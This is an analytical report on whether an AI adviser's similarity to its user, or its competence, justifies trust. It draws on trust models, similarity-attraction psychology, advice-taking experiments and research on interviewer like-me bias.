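# Similarity and competence as grounds for trust in AI systems

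## Trust, competence and the ways a system can resemble its user

Much of the research on trust in AI systems, which spans psychology, engineering, computer science and philosophy, asks what leads a person to act on a machine's advice. One possible answer is competence, meaning how well the system decides, measured against outcomes or another standard independent of the person judging it. Another is similarity, meaning how closely the system resembles that person in manner, opinions, decisions, errors or reasons. People tend to like others more when they share attitudes or traits with them, a well-documented effect that psychologists call similarity-attraction. It is less obvious that similarity has the same effect when the adviser is a machine, or that it should.

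In a hypothetical example, a doctor in an emergency department has to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. Her hospital offers her a choice of two AI advisers. Someone later works out the right decision for 100 of her patients and finds that she got 80 right by herself.

| Out of 100 patients | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the doctor | 96 | 78 |
| Is right | 80 | 90 |
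| Is right where she is wrong | 2 | 16 |
| Is wrong where she is right | 2 | 6 |
| Is wrong together with her | 18 | 4 |

Adviser A is close to useless. It repeats her decisions in all but four cases, and in those it does as much harm as good. An adviser can correct her only where the two disagree, so its accuracy can exceed hers by at most the share of cases in which they disagree, which is 4 percentage points for A and 22 for B.

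But the doctor does not have this table. She sees at once whether an adviser agrees with her, but learns who was right much later, if ever. She correctly believes that most of her decisions are sound, so each disagreement looks to her like the machine's mistake. Adviser B would disagree with her 22 times, and she would be wrong in 16 of those cases. If she picks A and reports that she trusts it, her report does not show whether she trusts it because it decides well or because it decides as she does.

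### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and delegation

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor (the one who trusts), whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Under both definitions, trust is a state of the trustor. *Trust Us*, a short paper on the two definitions, combines them. A person weighs the attitude against the risk they perceive, and this produces the willingness to be vulnerable.

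Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system that justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. The word is also used for qualities that lead people to trust a system, and *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) lists both definitions. Using one word for both makes it hard to ask whether a system's similarity to its user justifies trust, since similarity might well lead people to trust a system without justifying that trust. The rest of this report uses "trustworthiness" only for qualities that justify trust.

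Reliance means acting on a system's advice, as distinct from telling a researcher that one trusts it. Delegation goes further and lets the system make the decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its account of delegation. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, contrast delegation with consultation, in which a person asks for suggestions and keeps the final decision. The line can be hard to find in practice, because a doctor who signs whatever her adviser proposes has in effect delegated the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, borrows the distinction between formal and real authority from economics. It argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority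 while the manager still signs off every decision.

Each of these can occur without the others. Adviser B is trustworthy, but the doctor may still distrust it, much as the paper-mill operators whom Lee and See mention rejected automated controllers and so did not benefit from them. People can also trust a system that is not trustworthy, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did. They did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

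People can trust a system and still not rely on it because they lack the time. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but cannot engage it fast enough, and a doctor in the middle of a resuscitation is in the same position. She may also rely on a system she doubts, either because hospital rules require it or because it is the only second opinion available at four in the morning. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case between people, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague she does not trust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Delegation does not require much trust either, and an understaffed clinic may leave its appointment bookings to software that nobody there trusts much. Someone who wears an insulin pump that sets its own doses delegates the dosing to it without receiving any advice to act on.

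In Mayer and colleagues' model, the trustor takes a risk only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The doctor might therefore follow an adviser about a sprained wrist but overrule it about a head injury, even if she trusts it equally in both cases.

Reliance is especially hard to see when the user and the system agree. With adviser A, the doctor does what the system recommended at least 96 times in 100, but in those 96 cases she had already made the same decision herself. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a research measure of how often users and systems align does not show how the advice influenced anyone. They also note that a person might put high trust in a system that aligns with them without ever assessing its advice. Reliance becomes visible when the advice differs from what the person had already decided.

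Some philosophers object to applying the word "trust" to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray them, and on many accounts reliance that leaves no room for betrayal is not trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to medicine, arguing that if trust requires the trusted party to have the right motives, AI systems do not seem to be appropriate objects of it. By contrast, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that many people experience the relationship as one of trust while knowing that they are dealing with a machine, and that opaque, autonomous systems create the uncertainty that makes trust necessary. Researchers can study the attitude without settling this dispute, because the doctor has that attitude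 towards adviser A whether or not philosophers would call it trust.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier writers had named anything from one to ten characteristics that make a person seem trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduce them to three. *Ability* is the set of skills that gives someone influence within a particular domain. It does not carry over to others, so a firm may trust an employee with technical analysis but not with a call to an important customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trustor believes the other party wants to do them good, apart from any selfish profit motive. *Integrity* is the trustor's perception that the other party adheres to principles the trustor finds acceptable.

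Ability, integrity and benevolence can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor with outstanding ability and a spotless reputation, but no attachment to her, might use what she confides about her mistakes in ways that help the company but harm her. A kind mentor who does not understand the organisation might repeat her confidences to the wrong person and damage her career.

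Competence falls under ability, while shared values fall under benevolence and integrity. Integrity is defined partly by the trustor's values. Someone committed to profit at all costs is consistent, but only a trustor who accepts that principle will credit them with integrity. Similarity can also affect perceived benevolence. According to Mayer and colleagues, an employee who finds that a new supervisor shares her attitudes and preferences will perceive the supervisor as more benevolent. They describe no comparable effect on perceived ability, though whether people also judge similar others to be more able is an empirical question. The model treats all three characteristics as perceptions, and *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) notes that a trustor can therefore misjudge them, distrusting people who are trustworthy or trusting people who are not.

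The model needs some adapting to apply to machines, which have no goodwill. Lee and See replace ability with *performance* (what the automation does, and how reliably), integrity with *process* (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and benevolence with *purpose* (why its designers built it, and whether people use it as intended). Manzini and colleagues use two headings, competence and alignment with the user's values and interests, and put both benevolence and integrity under alignment. They consider the developer as well as the system. In their example, a user thinks of a holiday-booking assistant as a trusted friend, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. The assistant may be very competent at booking holidays without being aligned with the user's interests.

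There is a respectable case for caring about shared values, and it gets stronger as a person gives up more control. *Behavioural feasible set* summarises work by the economist Wouter Dessein, who argued that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to those of the person delegating. How much this matters depends on the task. Nobody's values affect whether a scan shows a fracture, but they do affect whether to offer major surgery to a frail man of ninety. An adviser could predict every outcome of that operation correctly and still be a bad guide for someone who ranks comfort above extra months. The values that ought to count in medicine are chiefly the patient's, so an adviser that shares the doctor's values may be a poor match for the patient.

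### Five kinds of likeness

"Values" is still too broad a term for the ways a system can resemble its user. There are at least five, and they differ greatly in what they could reveal about the quality of the system's decisions.

A system can resemble its user in manner and personality. Lee and See contrast software that uses phrases like "You should definitely do this" with software that prefers "Perhaps you should do this". A forceful doctor may prefer the first. But a developer can switch the phrasing without changing any recommendation, so a match in manner is not evidence of good decisions. Hesitant wording is informative when it tracks the system's actual uncertainty, whether or not it suits the user's temperament.

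**Opinions.** *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) treats opinions separately from personality. The distinction is useful because a system can share a user's politics but not their personality. An AI adviser might share a doctor's view that taxes should pay for hospitals, but this has no bearing on whether a patient with chest pain should go home. It might also share her view that her colleagues prescribe too many antibiotics. That is relevant to the work, but it counts in the system's favour only to the extent that she is right, which someone would have to check independently.

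**Decisions.** The doctor and the system admit and discharge the same patients, and the agreement rate measures how often. This likeness can be evidence of competence, as the invented figures show. The doctor's decision alone has an 80% chance of being right. That chance rises to about 95% when adviser B agrees with her (74 of 78 cases), but only to 81% when adviser A does (78 of 96). Agreement is therefore evidence of competence only if the trustor is competent to begin with and the system does not simply reproduce her answers. An alignment score, which measures how close a system's decisions come to those of a particular person or group, can indicate competence only under the same two conditions.

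**Errors.** Adviser A and the doctor might both fail to recognise heart attacks in young women. A shared error is not evidence of good decisions, and it removes the main benefit of a second opinion, because the doctor will not catch the system's mistakes where she makes them too. Familiar errors may be predictable, but predictability is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues, writing about managers, give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger" and is therefore predictable, but to whom nobody brings bad news.

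In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separate reasons from decisions with the case of a parent who puts family first and must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. One adviser recommends keeping the family time because being present is how a parent cares for children. Another recommends the same thing because refusing now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. A third recommends the promotion because the extra money is how the parent will care for the children in the long run. The second adviser shares the parent's decision but not the reasons, while the third shares the reasons but not the decision.

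Having reasons similar to the user's could be evidence that a system makes good decisions, and in one respect better evidence than reaching the same decision, because reasons also bear on future cases. If the doctor admits a patient because of an abnormal heart trace and the system recommends admission because of the patient's postcode, they agree by luck and may not agree about the next patient. Again, the doctor's reasons must be good, and the reasons the system prints must be the ones that produced its recommendation, which a fluent explanation does not guarantee.

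### Does likeness raise trust, should it, and can a metric built on it be gamed?

Discussions of likeness and trust often run these questions together, although they call for different kinds of answer.

Experiments with people can show whether they trust a system more when it resembles them. The effect may well depend on the kind of resemblance, and it may differ between what people report in a questionnaire and what they do when the system's advice goes against them.

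Experiments on trustors cannot by themselves settle whether likeness should raise trust, because that is a question about justification. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) provides a useful test by defining warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. If adviser A became worse at medicine but kept agreeing with the doctor, her trust would not change, so A's trustworthiness did not cause it. Trust can also fail this test when the system is trustworthy, as when a doctor trusts adviser B because its messages sound like her own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, her trust is well-grounded because B is trustworthy, but it is not justified because she has no good evidence for it. The answer can differ for matters of value, since a person who is about to let a system act for them has good reason to ask whether it shares their priorities.

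A developer who wants a high agreement rate with the doctor can game the metric by training a system on her past decisions, mistakes included, until it matches her views but decides no better than before. Adviser A could easily be the product of such mimicry. Manzini and colleagues raise a similar concern when they warn that companies with an interest in adoption could use research on what induces trust to build systems that induce it where it is inappropriate. The danger remains even if shared values are a proper ground for trust, because a hospital that rightly wants an adviser with its priorities may still buy one that has only learned to reproduce its answers.

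## Why people like and believe those who resemble them

Much of what psychologists know about similarity and liking comes from a procedure that the American psychologist Donn Byrne introduced in 1961. A participant fills in a survey of their attitudes. Before a later session, the experimenter fills in a second copy so that a chosen proportion of the answers match the participant's, then presents it as another participant's work. The participant reads it and answers questions about how much they like this stranger, mixed with others that disguise the study's purpose. Because the participant sees only the survey, the stranger's looks, voice and charm cannot affect the rating.

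Liking rises in a straight line with the proportion of agreement, so going from agreement on a quarter of the items to half adds as much liking as going from half to three quarters. Singh, Wegener and colleagues (2014), in *On the Importance of Trust in Interpersonal Attraction from Attitude Similarity*, found the same pattern among 90 students in Singapore, who read a supposed partner's views on 12 subjects, including divorce, the death penalty and belief in God. The researchers picked subjects on which local students split evenly, so that agreeing with a participant did not also mean holding the popular opinion. On a six-point scale, a "similar" answer was one step from the participant's own and on the same side, while a "dissimilar" one was three steps away on the opposite side.

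Singh and colleagues measured participants' attraction to a partner they didn't know and their trust in that partner. For attraction, they asked whether participants wanted to meet the partner, get to know them and work with them. For trust, they asked about the partner's benevolence and how comfortable participants felt with them, but not about the partner's skill. Attraction was about one point higher on a seven-point scale when the partner shared all of the participant's attitudes than when the partner shared none, and trust was almost two points higher.

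Similarity has a large effect on attraction, but the effect depends on how researchers define similarity. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 313 studies, Montoya, Horton and Kirchner found that attraction had a correlation of 0.47 with actual similarity (how closely two people's own answers match) and 0.39 with perceived similarity (how alike one of them thinks they are). The effect of actual similarity was largest when participants never met the other person, smaller once they interacted, and not statistically significant in existing relationships. Perceived similarity predicted attraction in all three settings. Some of its correlation with attraction may arise because liking someone makes them seem more similar. Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013), in *You Validate Me, You Like Me, You're Fun, You Expand Me*, note that people see more similarity to a partner than may actually exist. A user's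 opinion of how much an AI system resembles them is therefore a poor measure of actual resemblance.

### Why agreement might lead to liking

Byrne's own explanation was that agreement is rewarding. Someone who shares a person's attitudes confirms that those attitudes are reasonable. This feels good, and the person associates the good feeling with whoever caused it. If Byrne was right, the effect should come from the participant's improved mood and should not require any judgment of the stranger's abilities.

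Other psychologists proposed that people like those who resemble them because they expect to be liked in return. If so, similarity should matter much less once a participant knows what the stranger thinks of them. Condon (1977), in *Implied Evaluation as a Mediator of the Attitude Similarity*, reported that similarity did affect liking through the evaluation participants expected from the stranger, and questioned earlier work that had found separate effects for similarity and personal evaluations. If expected liking fully explained the effect, a chatbot would gain little by agreeing with its user unless the user thought it could like them.

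Most people think their opinions are sound, so they may also treat agreement as evidence of good judgement. If so, agreement should raise ratings of ability as well as likeability, and agreement on matters a person cares about should count for more than agreement on trivial ones. Similarity should also lose much of its influence once people have better evidence of someone's ability.

It is reasonable to take frequent agreement as a sign of skill if you are usually right yourself. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions and her colleagues decide independently of her. A colleague who is right 90% of the time will agree with her in 74% of cases (both right in 72%, both wrong in 2%), while one who is right only 60% of the time will agree with her in 56%. But if the doctor is guessing, and is right half the time, every colleague will agree with her in 50% of cases, however skilled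 they are. A doctor who overrates herself will therefore treat agreement as stronger evidence of skill than it is.

If people do reason this way, likeness makes an adviser seem competent, so likeness and perceived competence are not separate causes of trust. The doctor who prefers adviser A, which repeats nearly all her decisions, could sincerely say that she trusts it for its skill.

People seem to judge others' expertise by whether they agree with them, and they do this more than they should. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2013 experiment by Boorman and colleagues in which participants evaluated financial assets while seeing what others thought of the same assets. Before learning the right answer, participants raised their opinion of another person's expertise when that person agreed with them, which could be reasonable. But after learning it, they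 gave others considerable credit for correct judgements that matched their own and hardly any for correct judgements that did not. Their own opinion should no longer have counted in anyone's favour, and if anything, a person who was right where the participant was wrong deserved more credit.

The wider literature mostly favours the view that people draw conclusions from agreement rather than simply enjoy it. In *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, Montoya and Horton (2013) examined 240 laboratory studies and found that the size of the effect depended on the proportion of agreement, how central the attitudes were and how salient the information was. This largely fits the idea that people treat agreement as information. It is not decisive, because a defender of Byrne could answer that agreement about a cherished belief is also more rewarding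 than agreement about a trivial one.

It is also unclear what people conclude about a stranger who shares their attitudes. They might think the stranger is clever, or only that the stranger is on their side. Montoya and Horton (2014), in *A Two-Dimensional Model for the Study of Interpersonal Attraction*, argue that attraction rests on judging whether another person can help and whether they might be willing to. These two judgements correspond roughly to ability and benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust.

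In experiments like Byrne's, it seems to be mainly the latter. Singh and colleagues ran a larger study with 224 students and measured four things that might connect similarity to attraction. Expected liking accounted for 58% of the effect, trust for 39%, and positive mood for 3%. Agreement also raised respect, which they measured by asking whether the partner would be successful and make a good leader, but respect accounted for only 12%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the remaining effect of similarity was slightly negative once all four were taken into account.

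That counts against perceived ability as the main reason people *like* those who agree with them, but we can infer less from it about whether they would take those people's advice. Views on divorce and the death penalty are weak evidence of ability because there are no agreed correct answers to check them against, and participants may well have recognised this. The four measures also correlate with one another, and Singh and colleagues could not establish which comes first. A person might trust a partner because they expect the partner to like them, or the other way round.

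Outside the laboratory, several processes probably operate together. Sprecher and colleagues asked 620 American students about a real friend or romantic partner. Students who reported more similarity also felt more validated, were surer of being liked, enjoyed the other person's company more and gained more new perspectives from them. Each of these four factors explained part of the link between similarity and attraction, and being sure of being liked was the strongest predictor. Because the students answered a single questionnaire, the results cannot establish causation. None of the four measures was about competence. If people seek new perspectives, someone who is already confident of being liked may sometimes prefer a person who is different, because that person has more to offer.

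None of this quite explains why sharing one attribute with someone should affect people's view of that person's judgement in general. *Self-Essentialist Reasoning Underlies the Similarity-Attraction Effect*, which reports four experiments with 2,290 participants, attributes this to some people's belief that all their attributes come from an underlying essence. When they meet someone who shares one of these attributes, they assume that the person shares the essence too, and so expect, without checking, to agree with them about the world in general. In the experiments, similarity raised this expectation more among participants who believed more strongly in such an essence.

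### Taking advice from similar people

Liking a stranger is different from acting on what they say, and ratings of a stranger don't measure how much people rely on advice that conflicts with their own judgment. To measure this, researchers usually ask a participant, called the judge, for an initial estimate, then show them an adviser's estimate and ask for a final one. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* explains that the measure is how far the judge moves towards the adviser's estimate. A judge who first says 40, sees 60 and settles on 45 has moved a quarter of the way, which gives the advice a weight of 25%.

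Whether similarity increases the weight people give to advice can depend on what they are judging. In three studies reported in *The impact of information from similar or different advisors on judgment* (Gino, Shang and Croson, 2009), participants gave more weight to a similar adviser when judging their own actions, but to a dissimilar one when judging other people's. Gino and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the judgement is and how informative the advice seems. This is plausible, because someone similar to me is a good guide to how I would act but may add little to what I already think about other people.

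The finding needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it heavily. After questions arose about the data in some of Francesca Gino's other work, her collaborators set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected the data for their joint papers. The site includes this paper, but that is not in itself evidence that anything is wrong with the three studies.

A 2011 paper by Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky also examined similarity between advisers and the people they advise, on matters of taste. Listening to similar people is easiest to defend when the question is one of taste. If two people have liked the same twenty films, it is sensible for one to ask the other about the twenty-first, and there is no further fact about the film for a dissimilar critic to get right.

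The same habit is riskier on matters of fact, as an earlier experiment by the same three researchers illustrates. In 2009 they asked participants to estimate the calories in various foods and then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Some participants saw independent opinions, and others saw interdependent ones, which agreed more with one another but contained less information. The second group ended up more confident but less accurate than the first.

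Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, object that the experiment confounded the advisers' lack of independence with the closeness of their advice to participants' own estimates. Participants might have grown confident because the advisers agreed with one another or because the advisers agreed with them. If closeness alone is enough to raise confidence, a single system like adviser A, which echoes the doctor, could make her surer of her mistakes.

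### Political agreement and an unrelated task

In all these studies, similarity could have been relevant to the judgement, or participants had little other information to use. Marks and colleagues ruled out both explanations by giving participants direct evidence of each adviser's accuracy on a task unrelated to how the advisers resembled them.

Participants judged whether coloured shapes were "blaps". They thought they could learn the rule by trial and error, but there was no rule, and they were right about half the time. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as the claim that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four "sources". The sources were algorithms, shown as pictures of animals, but participants believed they were seeing the answers of earlier participants. Two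 sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on only 20%. Within each pair, one source was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%, which is no better than guessing. After every shape, participants learned whether they and the source had been right.

Participants then classified 120 new shapes without feedback. For each shape, they gave an answer, chose which of two sources to consult, saw that source's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them that a bonus depended on their performance, which gave them a reason to consult whoever was best at classifying the shapes. Each source was on offer in half the trials, so a participant with no preferences would have picked each one 25% of the time.

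The table shows the results of the original experiment, which had 97 participants, and then those of a second experiment, which Marks and colleagues ran with 101 new participants and small changes to the method.

| Source | Share of choices | Competence rating out of 100 | How often participants changed their answer when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
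| Like-minded, guessing | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
| Unlike-minded, accurate | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
| Unlike-minded, guessing | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

Participants noticed which sources were accurate, but they also wrongly rated politically like-minded sources as better at classifying shapes. In both experiments, they rated the like-minded source that guessed as more competent than the accurate source with different politics. They had seen each source classify 20 shapes. A source that is right 80% of the time is about 47 times as likely to get 16 of 20 right as one that guesses, so anyone keeping a tally would have needed a very strong prior belief in like-minded sources to discount that evidence.

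Both experiments clearly showed that people chose like-minded sources more often. The evidence is weaker for the most quoted result, that people would rather consult a like-minded guesser than an accurate source who disagrees with them about politics. That difference was statistically significant in the first experiment (30% against 24%) but not in the second (27% against 23%).

Averaged over the two experiments, shared politics added about 11 points to both a source's competence rating and its share of choices, roughly twice as much as accuracy did. But when a source contradicted a participant's answer, accuracy had the larger effect (last column). It raised the chance that the participant would switch answers by about 11 percentage points, while shared politics raised it by about 7. Shared politics therefore had a weaker effect on how participants responded to opposing advice than on whom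 they rated as competent or consulted. The comparison is imperfect because participants could not be influenced by a source they never consulted, and those who did consult sources with different politics may have been readier to believe them.

Marks and colleagues also tested why like-minded sources had more influence. After they controlled for how competent participants thought each source was, political similarity had almost no remaining effect on whether participants changed their answers. Perceived competence also explained about two fifths of the effect of similarity on whom participants chose to consult. This is the best evidence in this section for the view that people infer competence from similarity, even though participants could see how competent each source was and political similarity was irrelevant. The researchers suggest two possible explanations. A good impression in one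 area may affect judgements in others, which psychologists call the halo effect, or people may apply a rule that often works ("ask those who think as I do") where it makes no sense.

The result also shows how analyses of trust surveys can mislead. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether users rely on a system because it resembles them, and statistically controls for how competent they think it is. In these data, the effect of political similarity on changed answers would disappear, and the evaluator might report that participants cared only about competence. That would be true in a sense, but participants judged competence partly by politics. The evaluator needs to control for independently measured competence, such as the 80% and 50% accuracy rates here.

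The size of the effect may not generalise. The political sources differed by 60 percentage points in how often they agreed with the participant, while the accurate and guessing sources differed by only 30 points in how often they were right. This made similarity easier to notice than accuracy, and participants might have favoured accuracy more if the differences had been equal. Marks and colleagues also let participants continue only if they could reliably identify which sources were more similar to them, but set no such test for identifying which were more accurate. The similarity test excluded 57 of 154 people from the first experiment and 85 of 186 from the second. The remaining participants had all noticed the political similarity, and the effect could be smaller among people who pay less attention to it.

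The mediation analysis is also limited because the researchers varied politics and accuracy but only measured perceived competence. Something they did not measure, such as how much participants liked a source, could have raised both the competence ratings and the influence. They tested only political similarity, among American adults recruited online who chose their own advisers. They suspect that shared tastes in music or books would have the same effect, but leave that to future experiments, along with the effect of unsolicited advice. Participants also did not know that the sources were algorithms. Similarity might not help an adviser that people recognise as a machine, although participants in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* did rate chatbots that shared their opinions as more competent.

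## Interviewers who favour candidates like themselves

An employer choosing between candidates has much the same problem as a doctor choosing between advisers. An interviewer rates a candidate after talking to them for an hour or so, and the candidate's work later shows whether the rating was right. Psychologists who study hiring have spent decades comparing ratings with later job performance, and they call the correlation between the two *criterion validity*. Byrne's experiments didn't allow this kind of check, because the strangers were invented and nobody can say whether a participant was right to like them.

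The check is far from perfect. Employers never learn how the candidates they turned away would have done. They also usually measure performance by a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. *Systematic Overcorrection* (Sackett and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates of 0.52 and 0.60 for the typical correlation between their ratings. Supervisors may also share the interviewer's bias. *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?* (McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion, 2010) notes that some studies have found that supervisors rate employees of their own race or sex more highly, while others have not. If supervisors do favour people like themselves, an interviewer who picks candidates similar to the existing managers will look accurate, because those managers will rate the same people highly.

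### Early experiments and field studies

Like-me bias is an interviewer's tendency to rate candidates higher for resembling the interviewer, regardless of merit. In an early, much-cited experiment published in 1975, Rand and Wexley asked 160 undergraduates to play the interviewer. According to *Personal characteristics in performance* (2008), a post on a human resources blog, the students completed a questionnaire about their interests, then watched a videotaped interview in which an applicant answered twelve questions. They favoured applicants of their own race, and McCarthy and colleagues class the effect as medium, which they define as 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. But the students were not hiring anyone, and they would never have to work with the applicant or answer for a bad choice.

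In *Relational demography and similarity-attraction in interview assessments and subsequent offer decisions*, Goldberg (2006) studied 311 real interviews between 45 recruiters and 210 applicants on American campuses. Recruiters gave higher ratings to applicants of their own race and were more likely to offer them the job, but they gave higher ratings to applicants of the other sex. Similarity in age made no difference. The effects of race and gender worked at least partly through how similar the recruiters felt to the applicants and how much they liked them.

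The gender result is less secure than the race result because McCarthy and colleagues list it as not significant in their own summary of the study. It does have some independent support. *Do recruiters prefer applicants with similar skills?* (Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga, 2009) mentions research on Spain's entry exams for judges and prosecutors, in which candidates did worse when randomly assigned to a committee with a majority of their own sex, so similarity does not always raise ratings.

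McCarthy and colleagues tabulated 16 earlier studies, including those by Rand and Wexley and by Goldberg. Ten examined gender, and nine of these found no similarity effect. Eight examined race, and five of these found that interviewers favoured candidates of their own race. The effect was small in three of those five studies and medium in the other two.

### Two large studies of structured interviews

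Many of the earlier studies were small, and the two largest found no bias towards the interviewer's own race or sex. *An Investigation of Race and Sex Similarity Effects in Interviews* (Sacco, Scheu and colleagues, 2003) analysed the ratings that 708 interviewers gave to 12,203 applicants in college recruiting interviews and found no evidence of a similarity effect. Simpler methods that were common in earlier research gave different results on the same data.

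The simpler methods don't account for each interviewer having rated several applicants, about 17 on average. Suppose a White interviewer is generous to everybody and visits a college where nearly all the applicants are White. The high ratings will look like favouritism towards White applicants. Sacco and colleagues used multilevel models, which estimate each interviewer's general leniency separately. Some earlier reports of like-me bias may therefore have resulted from the way researchers analysed their data.

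McCarthy and colleagues studied 19,931 people applying for professional jobs at a US government agency. Two interviewers, assigned at random from a pool of 207, interviewed each applicant for about an hour. For White and Black applicants and interviewers, the estimated effect of sharing a race was no more than 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, and the margin of error rules out anything much above a tenth of a point. The other racial comparisons and the comparison by sex also showed no significant effect. There were only eight Asian and six Hispanic interviewers, so the results for those groups are less certain.

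In the first of three interviews, Black applicants received a raw average of 5.57 from Black interviewers and 5.31 from White ones, while White applicants averaged 5.14 from both. The other two interviews show similar gaps. These gaps nearly disappear in the multilevel model, which accounts for the fact that both members of a panel rated the same person. If a Black and a White interviewer gave the same Black applicant nearly equal scores, the gap in the averages must have another cause. Perhaps Black interviewers happened to see stronger Black applicants.

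Panel members may also have influenced each other. They heard the same answers and discussed any disagreement of more than two points, so if they both favoured an applicant for the wrong reasons, the model would attribute their high ratings to the applicant's merit. McCarthy and colleagues checked whether ratings depended on the racial make-up of the panel and found no meaningful effect, which makes this less likely.

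Both studies used highly structured interviews, in which the employer decides in advance what interviewers will ask and how they will score the answers. The most detailed description of structure, which Campion and colleagues published in 1997, has 15 components. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, divide them into those that concern content and those that concern evaluation. On content, interviewers:

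- base their questions on an analysis of the job
- ask every candidate the same questions
- limit prompts and follow-up questions
- use better types of question, such as how the candidate handled a past situation
- ask more questions or allow more time
- control what other information they have about the candidate
- take the candidate's own questions only at the end.

To evaluate candidates, interviewers rate each answer separately, use scales that describe good and poor answers, and take detailed notes. The employer trains several interviewers and uses the same ones for every candidate. They do not discuss candidates between interviews, and a formula combines their ratings.

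Few interviews have all of these features. Levashina and colleagues examined 104 descriptions of structured interviews in the research literature and found that a typical one had about six components. About three quarters asked every candidate the same questions, but only 11% combined the ratings by formula.

McCarthy and colleagues, whose interviews included all 15, argue that structure prevents bias by giving interviewers relevant information about the individual and making them use it. People rely on group membership when they know little else about someone, and they tend to stop looking for more information once they have a plausible impression. An interviewer who must score nine answers and may have to defend the scores to a colleague cannot stop so early.

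This is plausible, but the agency held no unstructured interviews for comparison, so the study cannot show that structure made the difference. Earlier research gives the idea only mixed support. A study of 400 applicants to Irish banks found no effect of gender similarity, even though the interviews were unstructured. Another study, of 153 police officers seeking promotion, found a medium effect of race similarity in interviews that the paper describes as highly structured.

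### Similar attitudes, backgrounds and personalities

The two large studies concern only race and sex, and people who share both can disagree about almost everything else. A structured interview might stop interviewers from favouring their own race and still let them favour candidates who think like them. If the scoring guide asks for "good judgement" in a workplace dilemma, an interviewer may well give the highest mark to the candidate who would do what they would have done.

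There is less evidence on these other kinds of similarity, and it is inconsistent. *Political Affiliation and Employment Screening Decisions* describes two experiments in which participants used social media to screen job applicants. How hireable they rated an applicant depended on how strongly they identified with or against the applicant's political affiliation. However, *Similarity Bias and Ratings of Applicants* (1998) reports no effect of similar personal backgrounds in 108 pairs of corporate recruiters and student applicants. Researchers at EHL, a hospitality business school, asked 135 recruiters to rate 14 fictitious candidates and found no preference for candidates whose personality matched the recruiter's.

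Politics may matter more because people have strong feelings about it, whereas few people dislike someone for being less extraverted than they are. Recruiters may also look for similarities that questionnaires miss. *You remind me of myself … you're hired!* (2013), a short newsletter item from The HR Specialist, reports a study from Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. The study found that, at the interview stage, employers most often judged candidates by their similarity to the interviewer.

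### Do interviewers like similar candidates or expect them to do well?

An interviewer might favour a similar candidate because they enjoy the candidate's company or because they expect the candidate to do the job well. García, Posthuma and Colella (2008), in *Fit perceptions in the employment interview*, tested both explanations with 118 real pairs of interviewers and candidates. Interviewers who felt more similar to a candidate thought the candidate fitted the job better. Their expectations of the candidate's performance explained this link, but how much they liked the candidate did not. In the experiment with coloured shapes, participants likewise thought sources who shared their politics were more competent.

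García and colleagues conclude that interviewers are more rational than previous research suggested, which seems too generous. Similarity to an interviewer is a sign of ability only if the interviewer is good at the job, just as agreement with a doctor is a sign of a colleague's ability only if the doctor is good. A mediocre manager may feel just as confident as an excellent one. García and colleagues question interviewers' neutrality too, because human resources staff were more likely than line managers to see applicants as similar to themselves.

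Barragán Díaz, Ramírez Marín and Medina Díaz (2019), in *The Irony of Choice in Recruitment*, disagree about liking with García and colleagues, who, they argue, did not ask how much interviewers liked the applicant as a potential employee. In their own experiments, master's students with human resources experience played recruiters and read CVs. In the first, 42 students each compared two equally qualified candidates, one of whom shared the student's surname or birthday. Across the experiments, feeling similar to a candidate led students to like the candidate more, which led them to infer greater ability, motivation and trustworthiness.

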